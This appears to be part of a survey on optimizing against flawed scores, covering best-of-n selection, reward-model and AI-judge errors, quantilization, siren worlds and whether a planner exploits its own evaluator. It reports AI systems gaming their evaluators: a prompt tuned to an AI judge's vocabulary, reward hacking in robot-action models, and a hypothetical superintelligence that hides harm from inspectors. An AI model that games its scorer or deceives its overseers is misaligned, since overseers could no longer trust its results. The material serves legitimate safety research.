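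Eight draws include output 3, the best one, 75% of the time and output 5 only 4% of the time, so surrogate A usually does well. With 100 draws, output 4 or output 5 is almost always among them and gets the highest score. Surrogate B fails with only two draws, because they include output 1 75% of the time.

A test on random answers would quickly show that surrogate B has a high mean squared error, 0.41 compared with 0.016 for surrogate A. But a test on 100 random answers has a 61% chance of missing output 5, which a search over 1,000 answers selects more than 99% of the time.

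Wahi represents training as a free adjustment of the distribution, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × score) and then rescales, with the strength λ between 0 and 20. A prompt is less flexible because the surrogate determines only one number, t, between −2 and 2. The prompt multiplies the probabilities by e^(t × f), where f is fixed at −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs 1 to 5. A positive t shifts probability toward output 5, and a negative t shifts it toward output 1.

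| Method | Highest true value with A | Final true value with A | Final true value with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adjustment, up to λ = 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, up to n = 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt, t limited to ±2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The prompt does well with surrogate A because its limits prevent it from concentrating on output 5. The same limits don't protect against surrogate B, because even a modest shift toward output 1 ruins the result. The final values depend on where Wahi stopped. If λ could grow without bound, free adjustment would end on the same output as best-of-n.

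A limit on KL divergence also works for one surrogate and not the other. Always giving output 5 requires a divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3, but always giving output 1 requires only ln 2, or about 0.7. A cap of 1 would therefore keep the system from concentrating on output 5 but let it give output 1 every time.

Real prompts need not follow Wahi's formula, but prompt revisions can exploit a surrogate in practice. In a case Wahi reports, a revised prompt used the vocabulary an AI judge preferred. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

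### When accuracy predicts the quality of selection

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better of two answers higher. But two reward models with the same accuracy can select very different answers. Suppose one ranks answers correctly except that it reverses the order within the worse half, and another reverses only the order within the better half. Both have 75% accuracy on random pairs. If each selects its highest-scoring answer from eight random draws, the first model's selection is at the 89th percentile of true value on average, and the second's is at the 61st. With 100 draws, the averages are the 99th and 51st percentiles.

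*Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines errors of the first kind, among others, and concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward outputs. It adds that a reward model can guide training effectively if it ranks good outputs correctly. That is true only if no bad output also gets a top score, as output 5 does in Wahi's example. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a real output like this, a long step-by-step solution to a math problem that scored at the 99.8th percentile even though it was wrong and ignored the required format. The paper proposes lowering the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, and its measure of unfamiliarity flagged this one.

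Studies disagree on whether benchmark accuracy predicts selection in practice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used a range of reward models for best-of-n on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average benchmark scores and their average task scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models serve individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-n results, compared with 0.09 for two other benchmarks.

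These results conflict less than they seem. *RewardBench 2* averages over many tasks, and most have answers that are right for everyone, so a generally stronger reward model does better on both measures. Its correlation was lower for individual tests of following instructions and recalling facts. The correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* are all multiples of 1/35, which fits a comparison of only six reward models. Two unrelated rankings of six models have a correlation of 0.5 or more about 15% of the time, so the low figures are weak evidence either way.

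Neither comparison shows how well a reward model chooses among answers to a single prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers to all prompts, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by the judge's score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

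Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and a judge that scores those prompts higher looks accurate overall. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so scoring some prompts higher than others doesn't help it pick the best answer.

Ties were a further problem, because the judge scored both answers equally in two-thirds of the pairs. If four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all get the same score, choosing among them at random has an expected regret of 0.16. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties to 3.9% and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% on the same 7,000 pairs. The result is somewhat better than it would be on ordinary pairs, because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately bad answer.

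### Whole papers and paragraph edits

Agreement can disappear when the options are slightly different versions of one text. An author who can't query a slow evaluator many times might use a fast scorer to choose revisions. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, tested this with a simple classifier based on word counts and document features. The slow evaluators were two 3-billion-parameter language models trained to predict whether a conference will accept a paper. The classifier takes 7 milliseconds per paper, compared with 1.4 seconds for each predictor. The predictors' scores serve as the true value here, although a higher score need not mean a better paper.

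On 1,667 papers, the classifier looked like a good surrogate for the first predictor. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the classifier scored the accepted one higher 70% of the time, and the predictor 72%. A language model then rewrote single paragraphs, and automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed facts or the strength of claims, leaving 3,321 rewrites of 198 papers. For each paper, Yang and Wang ranked the rewrites by the change in each scorer's score, then compared the rankings.

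| Scorers compared | Correlation on whole papers | Average correlation on edits to the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and first predictor | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| Classifier and second predictor | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| The two predictors | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Yang and Wang also ran searches on another 128 papers, with limits of 1, 8, 64 and 512 classifier evaluations. Each search could combine up to eight edits. An adaptive search added the best edit at each step, and a random search tried combinations and kept the one the classifier scored highest. With 512 evaluations, the adaptive search raised the classifier's score by 0.064 standard deviations and the random search by 0.053, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between papers. Neither search measurably raised the predictors' scores.

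The classifier's pick from five edits scored within 0.005 standard deviations of a random pick on both predictors. Choosing with the predictor itself gained 0.076 standard deviations for the first predictor and 0.052 for the second, or 1.8 and 1.3 points out of 100. The possible gain was therefore small, but the classifier achieved no detectable part of it.

Noise in the predictors explains only part of this. Adding a single space to a paper changed the predictors' scores about half as much as a rewrite did, but each predictor's rankings of the edits before and after such a change still had a correlation of about 0.75. A more likely cause is that acceptance decisions carry little information about which wording of a paragraph is better. Copies of the classifier trained on separate halves of the data agreed only weakly about edits.

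The result covers changes in presentation, one main classifier, and two predictors built from the same base model. Yang and Wang also cite an earlier study with larger revisions, in which two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.80 on original papers but only 0.09 to 0.42 on the gains from revising them.

The three studies measured agreement over increasingly similar options. *RewardBench 2* compares averages over many prompts, Landesberg compares answers to one prompt, and Yang and Wang compare versions of one paper. As options become more alike, broad signs of quality no longer separate them, and the choice depends on small differences that the scorer may never have learned to judge. A surrogate should therefore be tested on answers to the same prompt if it is used for best-of-n, and on revisions if it is used to choose among revisions.

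### What the base model can supply

Best-of-n can return only answers that the language model produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this limit with a coverage coefficient, C. For each answer that a better policy gives, they calculate how many times more often that policy gives it than the base model does. C is the average of this ratio over the better policy's answers. If 1% of the base model's answers are good and the better policy gives only those, in the same proportions, C is 100.

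Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on the base model's answers. Once n is large enough, the shortfall of best-of-n from the better policy is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term falls as n grows, because the draws are more likely to include answers as good as the better policy's. The second term grows, because selecting from more draws gives more weight to errors. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, so the mean squared error on selected answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall grows at about this rate.

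Poor coverage hurts even with the best choice of n. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, all of the reward model's squared error could come from the good 1% of answers, with an error of 0.1 on each. This would be hard to see in the average over all answers. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4, which is 0.025 here.

Best-of-n does not always come close to this limit. With the best n, its guaranteed shortfall is proportional to the cube root of Cε², ignoring logarithms, while the limit is proportional to the square root. If Cε² is 0.001, the cube root is 0.1 and the square root is about 0.03. Best-of-n achieves the square-root rate if the better policy gives no answer more than about C times as often as the base model does, but it falls behind when the better policy depends heavily on a few answers that the base model almost never gives.

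Huang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. This limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many answers the program draws. As n grew on a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the alternative kept its gains. The developer still has to choose how strict the limit is, and the best choice depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

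### Scoring an answer step by step

A program can also score partial answers. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a beam search uses these scores to choose which partial solutions to keep, extends them in several ways, and chooses again. This saves computation on low-scoring attempts, but it also means that the surrogate affects which complete answers the search can reach.

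*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) calls a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. The search fails if it discards every viable partial solution at any step. If each step has a 2% chance of this, a 30-step search avoids it only 55% of the time. Best-of-n has to choose correctly only once, among complete answers.

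Trying more continuations at each step raises the chance that at least one is viable, but it also adds non-viable ones, any of which may get a high score by mistake. If the language model rarely continues correctly, non-viable continuations far outnumber viable ones, and trying more may not help much. Keeping w partial solutions instead of one offers some protection, because the search then discards all the viable ones only if at least w non-viable ones outscore them.

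The proof assumes that random scoring errors are independent and normally distributed. It also treats the loss of the last viable partial solution as final. That is true by definition, but a model that can notice and correct its own mistakes may have very few partial solutions it cannot recover from.

In Joo and Klabjan's experiments, step-by-step selection did not consistently beat best-of-n. On 500 competition math problems, with 16 parallel attempts, it solved 72.4% with one small language model, while best-of-n solved 75.2%. With another model, the two methods solved 63.2% and 63.4%. With 64 attempts, step-by-step selection was slightly behind for the first model and slightly ahead for the second.

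Their remedy assumes that similar partial solutions tend to share scoring errors. The search keeps the set with the highest total score minus a penalty for similarity. If B is the strength of the penalty, the amount subtracted is B × m for m identical partial solutions but only B × √m for m unrelated ones. The search is therefore less likely to keep only versions of one overrated idea.

This improved on ordinary step-by-step selection by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points on the same 500 problems. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35%, but much of that comes from two contests with 30 problems each, where a few extra solutions make a large relative difference. The method was also less sensitive to errors in the scores. When Joo and Klabjan added random noise with standard deviation 1 to the scores on 100 problems, accuracy fell by 12.7% with ordinary selection and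 by 1.4% with their method.

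## Searching over possible futures: siren worlds and the planner dispute

The options in a search can also be whole futures. Suppose a very capable program could describe any possible future and the steps leading to it, and people inspected the descriptions and chose their favorite. A future's true value is how good it would be, and the surrogate is the inspectors' verdict. According to a 2014 thought experiment, an unlimited search of this kind is very dangerous, even if the program describes every future honestly.

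### Futures that pass inspection

The thought experiment begins with a hostile superintelligence that can do harm only by choosing which futures to present. It would design a siren world, a future that inspectors find irresistible but that conceals terrible suffering. The inspectors can examine only a tiny part of a universe, so the designer has plenty of room to hide the suffering.

A search can find a siren world that nobody designed. If a siren world can be designed, it is one of the possible futures, so a search through all of them will reach it, whoever runs the search.

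A marketing world, by contrast, contains no deliberately hidden harm. Everything in it serves to impress the inspectors, and it may be good or terrible in every other respect. Siren worlds need both the suffering and the means to conceal it, so good futures may well outnumber them. But good futures would still score below marketing worlds. One future might be full of happy, independent people, and another full of puppets whose controller can make them appear to feel anything. The puppets would score higher because the controller can fit them to whatever scale the inspectors use, while happy people rarely try to prove that they are happy. More checks don't solve the problem, because a statistical summary, an automatic test and a personal visit together make one longer inspection, and the top-scoring future is the one that best satisfies all three.

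The argument gives good reason to doubt that inspection has top agreement over all possible futures, but it doesn't yet show that the selected future would be terrible. Critics pointed out that if scores and true values were unrelated among the futures that pass inspection, the highest-scoring one would be as good on average as a random one that passes. It would be worse on average only if the features that raise a future's score tend to lower its true value.

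### Proxies that omit features of value

One reason to expect such a conflict is that appearances and real goods compete for the same resources. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. A state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. Raising any feature has a cost, and the total cost is limited. The proxy rises with some features and ignores the rest. The central theorem is as follows:

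In any feasible state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible level.

If an ignored feature were above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts, so the proxy would not be at its maximum.

Suppose true value is happiness x plus beauty y, where neither can be negative and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x = y = 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. Someone who starts at (3, 3) loses 1.75 in true value by maximizing the proxy, but someone who starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25.

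The theorem therefore doesn't show that maximizing a proxy makes things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition under which it does. Neth objects that their result requires the lowest levels of the ignored features to be low enough, and that their condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every truly best state has some ignored feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy always causes regret. Under Actual Balance, some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's, so maximizing the proxy makes things worse than they are now.

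If inspectors cannot detect some valuable feature of a future, and providing it uses resources that could improve appearances, the highest-scoring future will have as little of that feature as possible. This supports the case against marketing worlds. It also suggests that siren worlds would seldom score highest unless the hidden suffering helps to produce the appearance, because suffering uses resources too. But the theorem covers only the end point of full optimization, not how soon the harm begins, and a search that stops early may still improve matters.

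Neth considers a remedy called chill optimization: optimizing the proxy until true value starts to fall, then stopping to build a better proxy. People need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. A siren world would defeat this remedy by corrupting that judgment.

### How rare deceptive futures are

A later example from the same author uses invented frequencies to illustrate the case for a limited search. In it, one future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive, meaning a siren or marketing world. The search draws futures at random and takes the highest-scoring one. Any deceptive future scores higher than every acceptable one, and any acceptable future scores higher than all the rest.

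| Futures drawn | Acceptable ones expected | Deceptive ones expected | Likely selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | Acceptable, 63% of the time |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Acceptable, almost always |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 | Deceptive, 63% of the time |

These figures follow from the earlier formula for rare overrated options. If missing every acceptable future is as bad as selecting a deceptive one, the best search width is about 4.6 × 10¹⁰¹. The total chance of failure is about 5 in 10¹⁹ at that width and rises beyond it.

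Narrowing the search to a smaller random sample makes a difference when the chooser takes the highest-scoring future, because a single deceptive future is then enough to decide the choice, however many acceptable ones are in the sample. One critic objected that a smaller sample contains the same proportion of deceptive futures on average, so narrowing the search should make no difference. That would be right if the chooser picked at random from the sample.

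The harder objection is that the frequencies are assumed. If both kinds of future are equally common, a search of fixed width selects an acceptable one at most 25% of the time. If deceptive futures are 10²⁰ times as common as acceptable ones, no width works. Deceptive futures are said to be rarer because they must meet very specific criteria. This is plausible for marketing worlds, since they have the most extreme scores. It is less clear for siren worlds, because they only have to go right where inspectors look, while a good future has to go right in countless ways.

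The calculation also depends on random sampling. Nobody could draw 10¹⁰¹ futures, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical search would have to construct promising futures instead, as the text optimizer did in the reward model experiment, so the rarity of deceptive futures among random ones would offer no protection.

### Three ways to limit the search

The simplest remedy is to inspect a modest random sample of futures. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly include no deceptive ones, but probably no good ones either.

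A better remedy is to accept the first future that passes. With the frequencies above, the chance that it is deceptive is about 10⁻²⁰, however long the search takes. The inspectors need only ensure that most of the futures that pass are good. They don't have to rank the best ones correctly, because scores above the passing mark no longer matter. However, the chooser may settle for a future much worse than the best one available.

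The third remedy is to consider only futures that depend on a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁵ futures, or about 33.5 million. Even if one future in a billion were deceptive, the chance that this set contained any would be about 3%. People would choose the decisions because they matter, so these futures are also more likely than random ones to include something good.

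That estimate assumes that none of the decisions creates another optimizer aimed at the inspectors' approval. If one decision is whether to switch on a program that makes the world look as good as possible to inspectors, half of the futures, about 16.8 million, contain that program. A short list of options can therefore include the result of a vast search.

A critic of the argument noted that realistic futures may be safer because people's values influence which futures are likely, rather than because of how many there are. A list of realistic futures therefore already contains information about what is good. The policy prior similarly protects MuZero by directing the search toward actions the model predicts well.

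### Quantilization

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a general method for limiting optimization. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

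Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be its true cost, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Therefore

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under γ,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a.

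Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 causes 1,000 units of harm and the rest cause none, so the average harm is 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 10, even if the disastrous action has the highest score. In that case, a maximizer would cause 1,000 units of harm every time.

Accepting the first future that passes is a form of quantilization, where q is the share of futures that pass. Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. But a quantilizer gets higher scores for the same guarantee. With q = 0.01, its choice averages the 99.5th percentile of score, compared with the 99.0th for the best of 100 draws.

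Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on cost can have a higher expected score. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden cost could lie on that action. Among methods that stay within the limit, the highest expected score comes from raising the best-scoring actions to the limit and dropping the rest. *When to use quantilization* points out that this rules out the common alternative of subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then maximizing. Such an agent usually still picks a single action, which could carry all the hidden cost.

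The best q depends on the average hidden cost, k, in the base distribution. The guaranteed true value is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 0.5. With q = 0.1, the guarantee is 95 − 5 = 90. It is only 49.5 with q = 1, which means picking from the whole base distribution, and also with q = 0.01. With q = 0.001, the guarantee is about −400.

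Quantilization's guarantee holds only if the effects the score leaves out are all harmful. If the score can also leave out large benefits, a base distribution may look harmless on average because benefits and harms cancel out, while its top-scoring fraction contains only the harms. *when to use quantilization* concludes that imitating the base distribution is then the only method with any guarantee. If hidden effects are limited in both directions and no action can lose more than a modest fixed amount, maximizing the score may be better than either imitation or quantilization.

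*Reinforcement learning* offers a related result for an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the observed reward is wrong in a fraction f of states. At least a fraction 1 − δ of states should qualify, so the chance of picking one with a wrong reward is at most about f/(1 − δ). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √f)², or 0.19 if 1% of states have wrong rewards. An agent that picks the highest observed reward could end up in a state with a wrong reward every time, with regret close to 1.

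All these guarantees depend on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted one would come from, how to estimate its hidden cost, and how to choose an acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores. Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses separately at each of 20 steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

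A quantilizer might also build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI argues that it would rarely do so if the base distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true, because quantilizing protects against delegation to a maximizer only while such delegation stays rare among the actions the quantilizer draws from.

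### Does a planner attack its own evaluation?

So far, people have judged futures that a program proposes. A similar problem may arise inside a single agent if one part proposes plans and another scores them. Suppose designers train an agent to make diamonds. The part that scores plans works well in ordinary cases but also counts a kind of imitation diamond that never came up in training.

On one view, any search for high scores is a search for errors in the evaluation, even if the agent has no hostile intent. Imitations take fewer resources to make than the real thing, so an agent with fixed resources can make more of them and score higher, and a good planner will find the plan that does this. The evaluation must then be robust to every plan the planner can think of.

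On the opposing view, wanting a high evaluation differs from wanting the thing evaluated. For example, a mother who wants her son to work hard could make him care about plans she would rate as hard work, or about working hard itself. Either son would study at first. As the son who cares about her ratings grows more capable, he looks for whatever raises them, and may find some strange argument or pattern that makes her rate a plan at ten million instead of eight. The son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for one. On this view, designers should therefore avoid building agents that aim at high evaluations or that try to find the highest-scoring of all possible plans.

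Defenders of this view add that a reflective agent, one that reasons about its own thinking, also chooses how to plan. People usually compare a few plans, produced by methods that have worked before. Someone who knows that clever arguments can mislead them won't pay a stranger to write the most convincing plan possible. A reflective agent could likewise ask its planner how diamonds form, without asking what it would rate most highly. It can still make mistakes. The hardworking son might let a friend operate on his brain after reading that surgery improves concentration, but he wouldn't have gone looking for that error.

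Critics reply that comparing only three plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because safety depends on where the plans came from. They also doubt that past experience confines a capable agent to familiar plans. A person who values saving lives may decide that copying minds into computers counts as saving them, even though no experience of it shaped that value. Similarly, an agent that can invent new ways to make diamonds can probably also invent ways to imitate them.

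Much of the disagreement comes from treating errors in prediction and errors in values alike. An agent has reason to guard against a plan that misleads it about what will happen, because the plan won't deliver what the agent wants. But if the agent correctly predicts that it will make imitation diamonds and values them as much as real ones, it sees no error to avoid. Reflection helps with errors in prediction but not with errors in values, which it may even make worse by helping the agent preserve the values it has.

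Defenders of direct goals say that an agent aimed at evaluations needs both a sound motive and an evaluator it cannot exploit, while an agent that wants diamonds needs only the sound motive. Critics answer that designers can't instill the right motive without judging the agent's plans accurately during training, which brings back the problem of evaluation. In one long exchange, both sides agreed that understanding why an agent chose a plan would help with either design, but they still disagreed about which design was more promising.

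### Filtering samples from a generative model

A generative model, a program trained to produce things like its examples, might supply plans without seeking out errors in how they are scored. Suppose someone draws 10,000 images from a model trained on faces and keeps the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. All five will probably be faces, although an optimizer that adjusted the pixels directly could find a meaningless pattern with a higher score. Similarly, an agent could draw plans from a model of sensible plans and keep the one that scores highest.

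Sampling from a generative model, like any random sampling, protects against bad options that the surrogate overrates only while those options are too rare to appear among the draws. Training the model on previously selected options could make the overrated ones more common.

In practice, filtering with best-of-n sometimes fails for language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

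The same study tested a softer rule with 75 candidates. This rule favors high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top one. The better settings raised the rate of safe task completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8% without filtering. Very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, so the softer rule was only a modest remedy. These results count against the claim that filtering is safe in general, but they don't show that a reflective agent would seek out errors, because the systems couldn't choose how to search.

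### Evidence that would separate the two views

Researchers could test the dispute by planting known errors in an agent's evaluation. They would first measure the rate p at which its plan generator proposes plans that exploit an error when scores have no influence on the proposals. If the agent only filters N independent proposals, it selects such a plan with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. A higher selection rate would show that the planning process steers toward errors. A selection rate that stayed near or below p as the agent became more capable would support the view that reflective planning avoids them.

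The test would have to include agents that can find the errors on their own, since both sides expect a weak planner to miss many of them. It should also distinguish plans that mislead the agent about their results from plans whose results the agent wrongly values. A reflective agent might avoid the first kind and still pursue the second.

Another test is to change the situation so that two possible goals require different actions. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent may learn to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin shows whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. Researchers could also put an agent in a situation where obtaining real diamonds and obtaining high evaluations require different plans, then see which plan it chooses. Such a test can distinguish only between goals that the researchers have thought to separate.
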